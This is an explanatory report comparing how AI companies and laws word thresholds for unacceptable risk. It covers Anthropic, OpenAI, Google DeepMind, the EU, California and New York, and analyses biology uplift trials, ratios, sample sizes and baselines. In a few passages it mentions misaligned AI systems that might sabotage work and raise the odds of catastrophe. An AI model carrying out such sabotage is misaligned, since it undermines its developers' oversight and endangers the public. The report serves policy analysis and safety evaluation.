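# Qualitative versus quantitative definitions of unacceptable AI risk

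## What is a threshold for unacceptable AI risk, and what do today's thresholds say?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, and governments that regulate them, try to state in advance which risks from those models are too great to accept. Some define these risks in words. For example, one threshold set by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Others use numbers, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, its score on a test, or a yearly probability of deaths. Either form can fail, because someone with a stake in the result can stretch the meaning of a word, and a model can stay under a number while being dangerous in a way the number does not measure. The wording of a threshold gets so much attention because the company that builds a model usually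 also decides whether the model has crossed it.

### Risk, thresholds and determinations

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the definition of risk from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten deaths and a one-in-ten-million chance of 100,000 deaths both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths, but few regulators would treat them alike. A limit on risk can therefore consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity.

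A threshold is a stated condition that, once met, makes a risk unacceptable unless specified safeguards are in place. At a summit in South Korea in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to name the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A developer may still sell a model that crosses such a threshold, but only with adequate safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model.

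The companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, policies that link each threshold to the safeguards it requires. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had a safety framework by the end of 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

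A determination is a developer's formal judgement of whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, close to what its policy required only after a crossing. This is precautionary treatment, in which a developer applies safeguards because it cannot rule out a crossing, without finding that one has occurred. A determination can also be based on models that do not exist yet. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that in November 2026 the company determined that it had met its AI research threshold because of what it expected from future models.

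Thresholds are one of several ways to decide which risks to accept. Engineers and regulators in other fields also ask whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", whether an operator uses the best available technology, or whether the people exposed have consented. These tests also appear in AI policies alongside thresholds, which causes some of the confusion about how strict a policy is.

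### Harm, capability and training compute

Koessler and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure. A risk threshold directly limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Their example is a rule that the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, as in the sentence about significantly helping people make weapons. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places heavier duties on the companies that provide them.

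Computation and capability are measurable proxies for risk. More computation tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands, but neither relationship is exact. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in capability because one had better data or algorithms. Equally capable models can also differ in the harm they cause. For example, a model that can coach a novice through growing a pathogen is more dangerous as a free download than on an isolated machine in a laboratory. A capability threshold treats these two cases alike, but a risk threshold does not.

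The order reverses for ease of measurement. A company can forecast its training compute before it has a model. It can test capability once the model exists, though this takes some effort and the results are somewhat uncertain. To estimate the chance of a mass-casualty attack, it would need to know who wants to carry one out, what else stands in their way and how much the model changes their odds. Koessler and colleagues call such estimates "still highly unreliable". They therefore recommend using compute as an early filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, capability as the main trigger for safeguards, and risk thresholds, for now, to inform decisions without settling them.

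They also describe how the types should connect. A company or regulator first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which maps the steps by which an ability of the AI system could lead to harm. It uses the model to find the capability threshold, which is the ability at which the risk would exceed the accepted limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back under that limit.

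Most published frameworks set capability thresholds without first stating how much risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and compares companies' safety practices, reviewed the frameworks in November 2025 and noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained how it had chosen its capability thresholds. Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy at the time that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Outsiders therefore can't tell from a capability threshold what probability of disaster the company considers tolerable. The company may not have put a figure on it internally either.

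### Words or numbers, vague or exact

Arguments about thresholds often conflate two distinctions. The first is between qualitative thresholds, which are stated in words, and quantitative thresholds, which are stated as values on a measured scale. Semi-quantitative thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues call them, fall in between and use ranges such as "1–5%" or "10,000–100,000 fatalities". The second distinction is between exact thresholds, which settle borderline cases, and vague thresholds, which leave them open. People who dislike "severe harm" as a criterion tend to ask for a number when they want exactness, but a quantitative threshold can be vague and a qualitative one can be exact.

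Thresholds are often both qualitative and vague. The phrase "significantly help" does not specify whether a model that cuts a novice's working time by a fifth would count. Koessler and colleagues cite an older example, Google's 2018 promise to proceed with a risky application only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". They call this a threshold, "albeit a very vague one".

A qualitative rule can also be exact. For example, a rule that no developer may give an AI model authority to launch a nuclear weapon contains no number, but an inspector can tell from the chain of command whether someone has broken it. Anthropic's policy has rules of this kind outside its thresholds. An organisation that reviews Anthropic's risk assessments may not hold a financial interest in the company, and anyone can check that without deciding what "significant" means. Exactness is a matter of degree,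 and the launch ban leaves some doubtful cases, such as a model that drafts the order for a general to sign. These cases are few, though, and a drafter can name most of them beforehand.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is quantitative and exact. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations falls below it and one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ falls above it, regardless of how much they differ in danger.

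Quantitative thresholds can also be vague. Suppose a company promises to stop once AI makes its research "twice as fast". This means very little without a baseline, such as last year's pace or the pace research would have today without AI tools. The company also needs to specify what it is measuring, such as the number of experiments per week or the improvement in the finished models. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 was unclear about what it was measuring when it referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to progress in what AI systems can do or to the productivity of researchers, and at the start of April Anthropic specified that it meant progress. Doubling productivity need not double progress, since progress also depends on computing power and other inputs.

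Even when a threshold is exact, it can be hard to tell whether a system meets it. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Whether a given aircraft meets that limit has to be estimated from test data and a model of how parts fail. Training compute can be estimated well, so an exact compute threshold gives a fairly clear verdict. But an estimate of the probability that an AI model contributes to a terrorist attack could be off by a large factor, so a developer may have little idea whether it meets an exact limit on that probability.

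A threshold can be exact or vague whether it is written in numbers or words. A flat ban in words is as rigid as a number, and a percentage without a baseline is as open to self-serving readings as a vague phrase. The objections that numbers are rigid and that words invite self-serving readings are therefore about exactness and vagueness, not about the choice between numbers and words. The advantage of numbers themselves is that readers can compare two of them to see which is stricter, or notice when a company changes one.

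### The wording of current thresholds

The table below covers three company frameworks and three legal texts. Anthropic's entry follows version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries follow the versions that the Future of Life Institute examined, from April and September 2025 respectively. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI intended to rewrite its safety rules. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code's safety and security chapter deals with the largest models. California's SB 53 dates from 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

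| Text | How it draws the line | Numbers | Matters of judgement | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Only for automated research: double the rate of AI progress, or replacing all research staff at a cost within a factor of 5 | "Significantly help", "serious potential", "substantially higher odds", "plausible" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
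| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "High": abilities that raise the risk of severe harm by existing routes. "Critical": abilities that open new routes | Severe harm: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical for AI research: a model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Whether an ability "meaningfully" raises the risk | Company leadership, on advice from an internal safety group |
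| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | None in the thresholds; numbered security levels for the safeguards | "Severe" harm; progress "substantially" beyond historical rates | The company's own governance bodies |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories set a measurable threshold for each systemic risk, with a safety margin | None supplied; the AI Act's 10²⁵ operations decide which models come under scrutiny | Which measure, which value, how wide a margin | The developer, under the eye of the EU's AI Office |
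| California, SB 53 | "Catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a model materially contributes to mass harm in one incident | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable", "material", "materially contribute" | The developer; the state's attorney general can sue |
| New York, RAISE Act | As passed in June 2025, "critical harm"; later amendments follow the Californian definition | 100 people or $1 billion as passed; more than 50 people or $1 billion as amended | As in California | The developer; the state's attorney general can sue |

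Three of Anthropic's four thresholds have no figure that would decide a case. The threshold for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, depends on whether it is "plausible" that such systems could commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe, but it does not quantify those odds. The threshold for novel weapons is somewhat more definite. It concerns models that can stand in for scarce world-class specialists. Anthropic explains in footnotes that there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists, that the team using the model might have millions of dollars, that the harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These rough magnitudes and the 2023 baseline rule out many readings, but they do not specify how well a model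 must perform to "functionally substitute" for a specialist.

Only the threshold for automated research has a numerical test, and even that test depends on whether the doubling is "plausibly" the work of AI. The company has revised the test twice since February 2026.

Similar words for harm refer to very different amounts of it. An incident that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition but would fall well short of "severe harm" in OpenAI's framework, which starts in the thousands of deaths. The financial thresholds are even further apart, at a billion dollars and hundreds of billions. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses statutory definitions like California's in separate documents. These comparisons would be impossible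 if all three had described harm only with adjectives.

The Californian figures measure only severity. For likelihood, the legislature used the phrase "foreseeable and material" and gave no number. A one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of sixty deaths is presumably material, but the developer must judge at first whether a one-in-ten-million chance is, and a court would decide if the question ever reached one. The definition determines which risks a large developer has to address in its published framework, but it doesn't forbid anything on its own, and the developer chooses the capability thresholds.

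The EU has taken a similar route. In the Future of Life Institute's wording, the Code requires signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk, explain how these guide their decisions, and add a margin for uncertainty. This requires more precision than the other legal texts do, but each company still chooses its own scale and values, so two signatories could comply with quite different thresholds. Legislators have so far set numbers for the size of a harm and the size of a training run, but not for the maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe, which a risk threshold needs.

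One of the thresholds for AI research in Google DeepMind's framework refers to progress beyond "historical rates" but does not give a figure for those rates. The numbers in the framework describe safeguards, for which the company recommends levels on a scale by the think tank RAND that grades security by the strength of the attackers it can withstand. Anthropic also refers to that scale in its recommendations. Companies seem more willing to assign numbers to their defences than to the danger, perhaps because they build the defences themselves.

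The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For every threshold, the policy now lists what the company will do whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding standard that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. In narrow circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, the company promises to delay development until it meets the more demanding standard. That standard requires "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Whether an argument is strong is a matter of opinion, so even if every threshold in the table became a number, a large part of Anthropic's policy would still depend on a judgement about whether the safeguards suffice.

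### How Anthropic moved from numbers towards words

Anthropic's policy has the longest public record of changes, and its early versions contained more figures than later ones. The September 2023 version required testing every three months. It called for testers to use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities, and for a sixfold margin in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) between the models under test and those that might be dangerous. It also relied on tests specified in advance.

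In October 2024 the company replaced most of this. It lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the 1% rule and the sixfold margin, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be. It also replaced tests chosen beforehand with an "affirmative case" that a model is far enough from the threshold, arguing that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger too early. In the 2026 rewrite, the company said that fixed lists of security and deployment controls for future models had proved "overly rigid", and it now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make.

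There is a reasonable case for each of these changes. If nobody knows whether the right margin is threefold or thirtyfold, specifying sixfold gives a false impression of knowledge. But the changes also removed specific requirements that made small lapses easier to identify. Anthropic reported in an October 2024 review that its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that both lapses posed minimal risk, and was probably right, but it could find and admit them because it had a date and a factor to compare with. It is hard to imagine a company reporting a similarly small shortfall in an affirmative case.

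### Who decides

In most of these texts, the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, have to approve only when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous. Outside review is compulsory when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the risk report omits information a reader would need to judge it. Company insiders or the trust decide whether the public version omits such information.

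Anthropic acknowledges that one actor's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and says third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. GovAI's commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the transparency of the company's new risk reports but says they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

Outsiders have since gained some access to company information. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like that of employees. In the same month, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had seen non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low,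 but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI research. Even though the threshold includes a number, two careful readers with much the same evidence could disagree about whether it had been crossed.

### How outside graders marked the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI have graded the frameworks in the most detail. They scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and a reason for each score. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover finding, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

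The companies scored worse on quantification. The graders expect a company to state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. They also look for measurable indicators of danger, each paired with a measurable indicator of how well the safeguards work. When a danger indicator reaches a set value, the company should be obliged to bring the paired safeguard indicator to a set value too. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The composite of best practices scored only 39% on risk analysis as a whole, against 75% on governance. Companies can copy governance models from other industries, but the graders suggest that analyzing AI risk may need methods that do not exist yet.

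They object more to vagueness than to a lack of numbers. They criticize terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" because the companies attach no measurable conditions to them, "quantitative or qualitative". A condition stated in words would have satisfied them on that point if an observer could tell whether it had been met.

The marks warrant some caution. The grading criteria come from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues, and Campos is also one of the graders, so the marks measure how closely companies follow one approach to risk management. Someone who thinks probabilities of AI catastrophe are guesswork will not be concerned by a low mark for failing to publish them. The graders also state that they check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could raise its mark by publishing a poorly founded figure. The marks also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

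The Future of Life Institute's indicator of November 2025 does not grade companies on this point but describes each company's approach in prose. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the most numerical thresholds. Its model was supposed to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to give dishonest replies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The institute observed that xAI had not tied either limit to a particular route to harm or to any safeguard. The limits are exact as scores, but a reader can learn almost nothing from them about how much danger xAI would accept.

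For the other companies, the institute found mainly qualitative thresholds with no clear link to specific tests. It found no framework at all from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Some of the vagueness in the published frameworks was deliberate. Anthropic shared its list of worrying weapons-related abilities only with selected bodies, including the AI Safety Institute, and Meta withheld the details of its threat scenarios for security reasons. A precise public description of such abilities could help someone build a weapon, so a company's internal thresholds may be more exact than its published ones. But security doesn't justify every vague term. Meta's July 2025 framework separates models it may release from models it must hold back according to whether they provide "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe, and publishing a figure for "significant" would not help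 anyone build a weapon.

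## What does "significant uplift" mean in numbers?

Uplift is how much access to an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with a stated situation without the model. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit through which large AI developers share safety practices. According to its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, its members' thresholds for biological weapons all describe the uplift that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Each developer has to judge for itself how much uplift meets that description.

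A number for "significant" uplift is not enough without specifying who receives the help, what task it helps with, and what that person could have done without it. The thresholds in force in May 2025, which the brief reproduces, differ on all of these points. Anthropic's covered people with a basic scientific education, some funding and up to a year to spend, while Microsoft wrote separate thresholds for beginners, people with some training and holders of doctorates. Google DeepMind counted help with laboratory procedures that have both peaceful and dangerous uses. Amazon counted only help that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, which is much harder to achieve. Anthropic compared the model with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever is publicly available now. A model that doubled a novice's success rate could therefore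 cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if both companies agreed that doubling is significant.

Researchers who run uplift experiments have the same trouble with the word. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the term doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity it estimates, or whether the effect is an improvement.

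### How an uplift trial works

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026) explains that this did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. One of METR's researchers worked with the research group Active Site to test this, in what is so far the largest trial of its kind in a physical laboratory.

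Uplift trials use the same method as medical trials. Researchers recruit the kind of people they are worried about and randomly assign them to a group with access to AI or a control group without it, so that the keener or cleverer participants don't end up mostly in one group. They decide what each group may use and give both the same task. Someone who doesn't know which group each participant was in grades the work, and the researchers then compare the two groups' success rates.

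*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone could search the internet. The 77 people in the AI arm could also use the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools on the devices and the network for the 76 people in the control arm. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

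The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three tasks at the core of the process. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

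Other results favour the AI arm. It had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although no difference was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who had enrolled. A cell-culture task came closest to significance, with 68.8% of the AI arm completing it against 55.3% of the control arm. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

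Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success on a typical task of this sort by about 1.4. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They built this model after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. They concluded that AI gave a modest benefit and did not substantially increase the completion of complex laboratory work.

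AI helped novices much more with problems on a computer than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some with up to 13 hours per problem. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores for comparison. The evidence is thinner than the number of participants suggests, since only ten people in total answered the six sets of written questions. But the lower end of the interval is still above the upper end of the one from the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two results, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

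Most of the novices in the screen study also did worse than the AI models alone. They were using the tools poorly, so the trial measured their skill with AI as well as the AI's ability. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figure as an estimate of the worst case, because a user with more practice might get more out of the same models. A threshold about what a model can do for "individuals or groups" does not specify whether it applies to the average participant in a trial or the best one.

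### Ratios, percentage points and deaths

Even when the people, the task and the baseline are fixed, uplift can be expressed as a single number in several ways, including as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a model doubles novices' success rate on two tasks, from 1% to 2% on the first and from 20% to 40% on the second. If a thousand people tried each task, the model would add ten successes on the first and two hundred on the second. A limit of "no more than twice the baseline" would permit both results, while a limit of "no more than ten percentage points above the baseline" would permit only the first.

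The measures can also rank the same results differently. The three tasks below are invented, and each has an assumed number of deaths if an attempt succeeds.

| Task | Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Difference | Deaths per successful attempt | Added expected deaths per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | 4 | 3 points | 1,000 | 30 |
| B | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | 100 | 20 |
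| C | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 10 points | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Task A is the most worrying by ratio, task B by difference, and task C by expected deaths. A company that chose its measure after seeing the results could nearly always find one that made its model look harmless.

Expected deaths are closest to what people care about, but they require an estimate of how many people would try and how many would die, which a trial can't supply. There is a good argument that ratios are the next best measure. Making a weapon takes several steps, and if success at each step is independent of the others, the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances at each step. A model that doubles the chance at one step then doubles the overall chance, whatever the other chances are. An increase of ten percentage points at one step could change the overall chance by a lot or very little, depending on the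 other steps. The argument for ratios weakens when people can retry a failed step many times, because a low chance per try may then be no obstacle. A ratio is also a poor guide to the danger when another step, such as obtaining materials, stops nearly everyone.

The forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also expected real-world risk to rise by less than the uplift measured in a trial. They thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This judgement is about a hypothetical result and can't be checked yet, but it suggests that a threshold of fivefold uplift in a trial would be very different from a threshold of a fivefold increase in outbreak risk.

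### Two developers that put a number on it

Few developers have run human uplift trials on their own models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers as of July 2025 and lists a trial only for Anthropic. That trial appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model in May 2025.

Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The control group scored 25% on average, the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and the group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 2.53x and 1.70x.

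Anthropic also said that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while an uplift of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Results in between would be inconclusive. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" to the threshold that it could not rule out that the model had crossed it, and released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

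The uncertainty in the scores supports the caution. Anthropic reports them with a margin of plus or minus 13 points. If that is the standard deviation among nine or so participants, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, which includes the 2.8 threshold. If the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's score of 63% would have put the ratio at exactly 2.8.

No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5 in this trial, so only the threshold of 2.8 could affect the result. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so with the control group at 25%, the highest possible ratio was 4. If "raw uplift" means the gap between the two scores, it could not have exceeded 0.75 either. A ratio of 5 matches a gap of 0.8 when the control group scores 20% and the other group scores 100%, so perhaps Anthropic had such a control group in mind.

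Amazon's researchers have gone furthest in defining the adjective. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, treat an uplift as "material" when it passes two tests. It has to be statistically significant, meaning unlikely to arise by chance, and it has to amount to at least 10% of the range of the scale on which the graders score the plans. On an estimate of the probability of success, that is ten percentage points. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

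They applied this to 527 non-experts, who wrote attack plans for invented scenarios in the four areas. Some participants used an unreleased model from the start, some worked without it, and some wrote a plan without it on one day and revised the plan with it on another. This let the researchers separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one, and they required both to pass on the same measure. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The model gave material uplift only in the radiological area. Amazon then added safeguards for that area and reported that the altered model no longer exceeded the limits.

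Results in the same study depended heavily on the choice of test. Another criterion was met if experts rated at least 10% of a sample of the model's conversations as giving expert-level instruction. The model met it in all four areas, with shares from 19% to 69%. A company that read "material uplift" as "gives instruction as good as an expert's" would have found that the model crossed the threshold in four areas instead of one.

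Amazon's rule also measures uplift as an absolute difference, so it can miss large relative increases. A model that raised the estimated chance of success from 1% to 10% would fall one percentage point short of material uplift despite the tenfold increase, while one that raised it from 50% to 60% could qualify. In the rule's defence, graders can plausibly detect a difference of 10 percentage points, while a change from 1% to 2% in an expert's guess probably means nothing.

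In a safety framework, "significant" uplift means uplift large enough to matter. In statistics, a significant effect is one that is hard to explain by chance, which depends on both the size of the effect and the number of participants. A trivial improvement becomes statistically significant if the study has enough participants, and a dangerous one can fail to reach significance if the study is too small.

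### How many people a numerical line requires

Suppose a company sets its line at a doubling of novices' success and wants a trial that can detect one. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing the effect if it exists. For a comparison of two success rates, a common formula for the number of people needed in each arm is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

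where p₁ is the success rate without the model, p₂ the rate with it, and p̄ the average of the two. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.842 from the 80% power.

A rise from 5% to 10% gives a numerator of about 1.086 and a denominator of 0.0025, so each arm needs about 435 people. A rise from 20% to 40% gives 3.25 and 0.04, so about 81 people per arm are enough. A rise from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 per arm. All three are doublings, but the required sample grows quickly as the rates fall because the gap between the two rates shrinks faster than the random variation does, and the formula squares the gap.

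This is a problem for a threshold on weapons, since nearly all novices fail at the tasks that matter most. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish the core tasks, so they needed about 75 people in each arm. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were 5% to 7%. The researchers calculate that, at the control arm's rate, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. By the formula above, detecting a doubling of the success rate itself from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each arm, roughly four times as many as Active Site recruited for eight weeks of supervised laboratory work.

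A rule that sets a numerical threshold must therefore also specify whether the developer compares it with the best estimate or with one end of the interval. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate of uplift was 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the threshold is 2 and the developer has to act only when the best estimate exceeds it, the models of mid-2025 pass. They also pass if someone has to prove that the uplift is at least 2. They fail if the developer has to prove that the uplift is below 2, because the interval extends above 2.

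The burden of proof also affects how developers design their trials. If a trial has to prove that a model has crossed the threshold, the companies that spend least on testing are the least likely to get that result, because small, cheap trials almost never prove a crossing. Requiring proof that the model is safe gives companies a reason to pay for larger trials, since small ones almost never provide it. A threshold that specifies only a multiple omits the burden of proof, which is more important.

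Developers can detect uplift with fewer participants if they change what they measure. Anthropic could distinguish a score of 63% from one of 25% with groups of ten because it graded written plans, which can earn partial credit, whereas a laboratory task is either completed or not. Hong and colleagues got more information from their data by pooling tasks and counting intermediate steps. But a written plan is further from a weapon than laboratory work is. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also require hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. All its participants made critical mistakes, even those with AI, so the increase from 25% to 63% shows that the plans improved, although they still would not have worked.

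### The moving baseline

The uplift ratio depends on the baseline, and developers disagree about which baseline to use. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 10% with the best AI model of 2023, 20% with the best model that competitors now offer, and 22% with a company's new model. Novices succeed with the new model 4.4 times as often as with the internet alone, 2.2 times as often as with the 2023 model, and 1.1 times as often as with the competitors' best model. The new model crosses a threshold of 3 only when compared with the internet, and a threshold of 2 when compared with either the internet or the 2023 model. Compared with the competitors' best model, it would stay below almost any threshold, even though it is the most dangerous of these models.

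The Frontier Model Forum's brief gives the case for fixing the baseline at a particular year. If each new model is compared with what is already available, the baseline rises as models improve, and the apparent uplift may stay constant or fall while the absolute danger grows. The forum calls this a shifting goalpost. For example, if each release raises novices' success rate by a fifth over the previous one, no release looks alarming next to its predecessor, but after ten releases the rate is about six times where it started.

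The forum thinks a fixed baseline year may be too inflexible to last, since the surrounding risk changes. Eventually every new model exceeds a baseline from 2021 or 2023, even if it adds nothing to what is already available, so the threshold stops distinguishing between models. A past year is also difficult to reproduce in an experiment. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on the network, and even so four of the 76 people in the control arm reported some use of AI. Zhang and colleagues had their control group switch to a search mode without Google's AI summaries. Even with AI tools blocked, participants still read current web pages rather than those from the baseline year.

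A footnote in Anthropic's current policy sets the baseline for novel weapons as a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. By that definition, a trial whose control group has only the internet overstates uplift, because people in 2023 already had chatbots. The control group would need to work with a 2023 model. The Opus 4 system card also describes its baseline as the tools available in 2023, but the control group in its trial had only "basic internet resources".

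Comparison with competitors makes the most sense when a company is deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding the new one protects nobody. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of the company's first open-weight model that used Kimi K3, a competitor's model, as the baseline and found no statistically significant difference. Such a result is weak evidence of safety, because a strong baseline makes the true difference small and a small trial makes even a moderate difference hard to detect.

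The disagreement is partly about what the threshold should measure. A fixed baseline measures how much more dangerous AI has made the world since a given date, which a government would want to know when deciding whether to prepare. A current baseline measures how much danger one release adds, which bears on whether to release it. A company that uses a current baseline to judge the total increase in danger will report low uplift for each release, even if the small increases add up to a large one.

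### The zone of ambiguity

A developer could in principle avoid trials by relying on tests of the model alone, which are much cheaper. In these tests, the developer asks the model several hundred questions and compares its score with that of experts. This worked well while models scored poorly, because a model that can't answer questions about a task is unlikely to be much help with it.

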